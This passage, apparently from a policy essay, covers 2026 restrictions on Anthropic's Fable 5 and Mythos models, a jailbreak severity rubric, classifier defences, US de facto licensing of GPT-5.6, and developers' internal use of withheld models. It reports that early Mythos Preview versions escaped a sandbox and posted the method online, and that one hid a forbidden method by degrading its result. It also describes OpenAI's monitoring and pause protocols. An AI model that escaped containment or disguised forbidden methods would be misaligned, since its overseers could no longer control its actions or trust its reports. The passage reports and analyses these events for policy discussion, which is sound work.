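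This is a strong defence, but it comes from the company under restriction. Officials could also reasonably worry that if Amazon had found one gap within days, other people would find worse ones. Neither side had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
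- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

On these criteria the Amazon method would score low on at least the first.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. But if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic therefore also keeps records of customers' requests for 30 days to help it notice attacks spread over many requests. The new classifier interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one did.

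On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these terms or if circumstances changed.

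### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the model on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that the government had approved each company, a restriction OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House then cleared a general release for 9 July. Altman had wanted to open the model to everyone at once, and said publicly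 that OpenAI did not consider the restricted release the best process.

Officially, the system is voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence.

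Critics on the left and right soon argued that developers now needed, in practice, a government licence to release their models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the case on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made it more fully in August. The government had shown with Fable 5 that it could take a model off the market overnight, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree when, two weeks later, the government asked it to wait. Lutnick's words support this reading. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

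Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not create a licensing system because the order cites no law that would allow one, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without such a law. This is probably right about the order itself, but it gives developers little protection. The controls on Fable 5 relied on separate powers and lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take. A company that expects to lose weeks of sales if it refuses a request may comply even if a court would eventually take its side.

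The critics mostly object to how the government used its power, rather than to its having that power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "the worst version" of licensing, because the government used no formal tests or agreed thresholds and acted only after the model was on sale. It added that the government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so nobody could be sure that it acted for safety reasons.

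Secrecy has made this suspicion harder to answer. The administration finished its framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not, which leaves small developers who haven't seen the tests unable to prepare for them.

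At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes this as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The government can still keep the means to stop a release it dislikes while companies set their own standards.

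Writers before 2020 had partly foreseen this. Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected regulators to limit access to powerful AI as its dangers became obvious. Altman had asked in 2015 who would decide which party should have the technology. In 2026 those deciding included a few American officials working from unpublished rules.

### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview compared

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
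|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | Attacks on widely used software |
| Evidence shown | Test scores and hand-picked samples of text | Thousands of flaws in real software, and working exploits |
| What the developer withheld | Larger versions, dataset and training code | The weights, and all use by the general public |
| Who had access | A few journalists, then research partners | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more |
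| How long | Almost nine months | Nine weeks, until the public got Fable 5 |
| What ended it | OpenAI found no misuse, and others had built similar models | Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough |

The two cases differ most in their evidence. OpenAI showed in 2019 that its model could write convincing text, but the company had to guess how people would use it. Anthropic could show the software flaws Claude Mythos had found, and the software's maintainers could check them. Anthropic still had to guess how many attackers would use such a model and how much damage they would do.

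The two restrictions also ended differently. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, which it could never take back. Anthropic gave the public access to only some of its model's capabilities, through a service it had to switch off three days later. Mythos 5 remained restricted to selected organisations.

Nobody can prove that withholding prevented harm in either case, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Project Glasswing still produced more visible results in nine weeks than the GPT-2 delay did in nine months. Its partners found thousands of serious flaws, while OpenAI's delay produced some useful research and an unreliable detector. Finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it, though, and Anthropic itself said that repairs were falling behind.

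### What private models do before release

Companies use their withheld models heavily. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview to search software for flaws before the public had heard of it. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at the company, said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life. Anthropic published some of the results while keeping the model to itself and its partners.

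Anthropic's biologists did similar work with Mythos 5. Its protein designers estimated that the model sped up parts of their work about tenfold, and 9 of the 14 proteins they studied yielded strong candidates for new drugs. In another project, the model worked mostly on its own for more than a week. It collected data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a program to recognise the same type of cell in distantly related animals. Anthropic says this program did better than one recently described in the journal *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller, and plans to publish the results. Work like this can affect science and the economy even if outsiders never use the model.

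A private model can also cause trouble outside the company. The Decoder describes several incidents from Anthropic's internal testing of early versions of Mythos Preview. One version escaped a sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs), reached the internet and posted details of how it had escaped on public websites. Another obtained an answer by a forbidden method, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found that the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models, but warned that its mistakes could do more damage because it was more capable.

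The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also came from models that OpenAI was testing privately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed this work one project at a time. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

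OpenAI used to monitor only the private uses it considered most dangerous. It now requires automated monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

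OpenAI had another reason for these measures. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The Critical level applies during development, so OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. This was the first time one of its hacking thresholds restricted what the company's own staff could do with a model. By the autumn OpenAI had released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra.

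Few of the early writers considered that a developer might use a model it was withholding. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI treated the danger as beginning when outsiders got the model. Brundage and colleagues did the same in their 2018 report, which dealt only with deliberate misuse. Alexander's careful Dr. Good puts off building his superintelligence, so he has nothing to use in secret. Bostrom came closer by describing a developer whose system works but still needs six months of safety work. He considered whether a rival would overtake that developer, but not whether the developer might use the unfinished system in the meantime.

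Yudkowsky and MIRI saw the problem most clearly. They thought a dangerous system could do harm as soon as someone ran it, which is why Yudkowsky wanted an air-gapped room. MIRI also expected a careful project to use its AGI privately, for a few tasks that would protect the world. In 2026, the companies use their unreleased models privately for a wider range of work. Their staff use them for programming, biology and AI research, often on networked computers. The companies began to isolate the models properly only after something had gone wrong.

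Hibbard had already worried about what the owners of a secret system would do with it, and doubted that the public could know whether Dr. Good was good. That question matters more when a company uses a model internally while withholding it from everyone else, because the company decides how to use the model and outsiders learn mainly what it chooses to publish.

### Whether restriction is good for business

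A developer can make money from restricting a model, as Marcus argued when he accused Anthropic of using fear as advertising, and publicity is only one of the ways. The launch partners include some of the world's richest software buyers, who would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. Fable 5's safeguards against distillation keep the model's abilities from both people who might misuse them and Anthropic's competitors.

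A shortage of computing power may also have contributed. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it warned that it might not have enough capacity to keep the model in its ordinary subscriptions. A company that cannot serve everyone gives up less by restricting an expensive model to a few customers.

Willison (2026) answered the charge on the day of the April announcement. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare, because other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic also did things that are hard to explain as salesmanship. It gave Google, a direct competitor, access to the model, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which it said damaged its relations with them. These points are suggestive but not conclusive, since Google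 also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that companies might cite misuse to protect themselves from competitors, and asked companies to explain their reasons publicly. Anthropic explained its reasons in enough detail for Epoch AI and the British government to test its claims about hacking. Their results support the restriction, whatever the company's motives were. Outsiders have had less chance to judge the claim that Fable 5's safeguards became good enough in the first week of June.

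OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that the restriction was more than marketing. Machine Herald (2026) reports that Altman publicly dismissed Anthropic's approach that spring. Days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began offering a small group of vetted teams GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model that refused fewer security tasks. It may have decided that the danger was real, or that a restricted model was a good way to win security customers.
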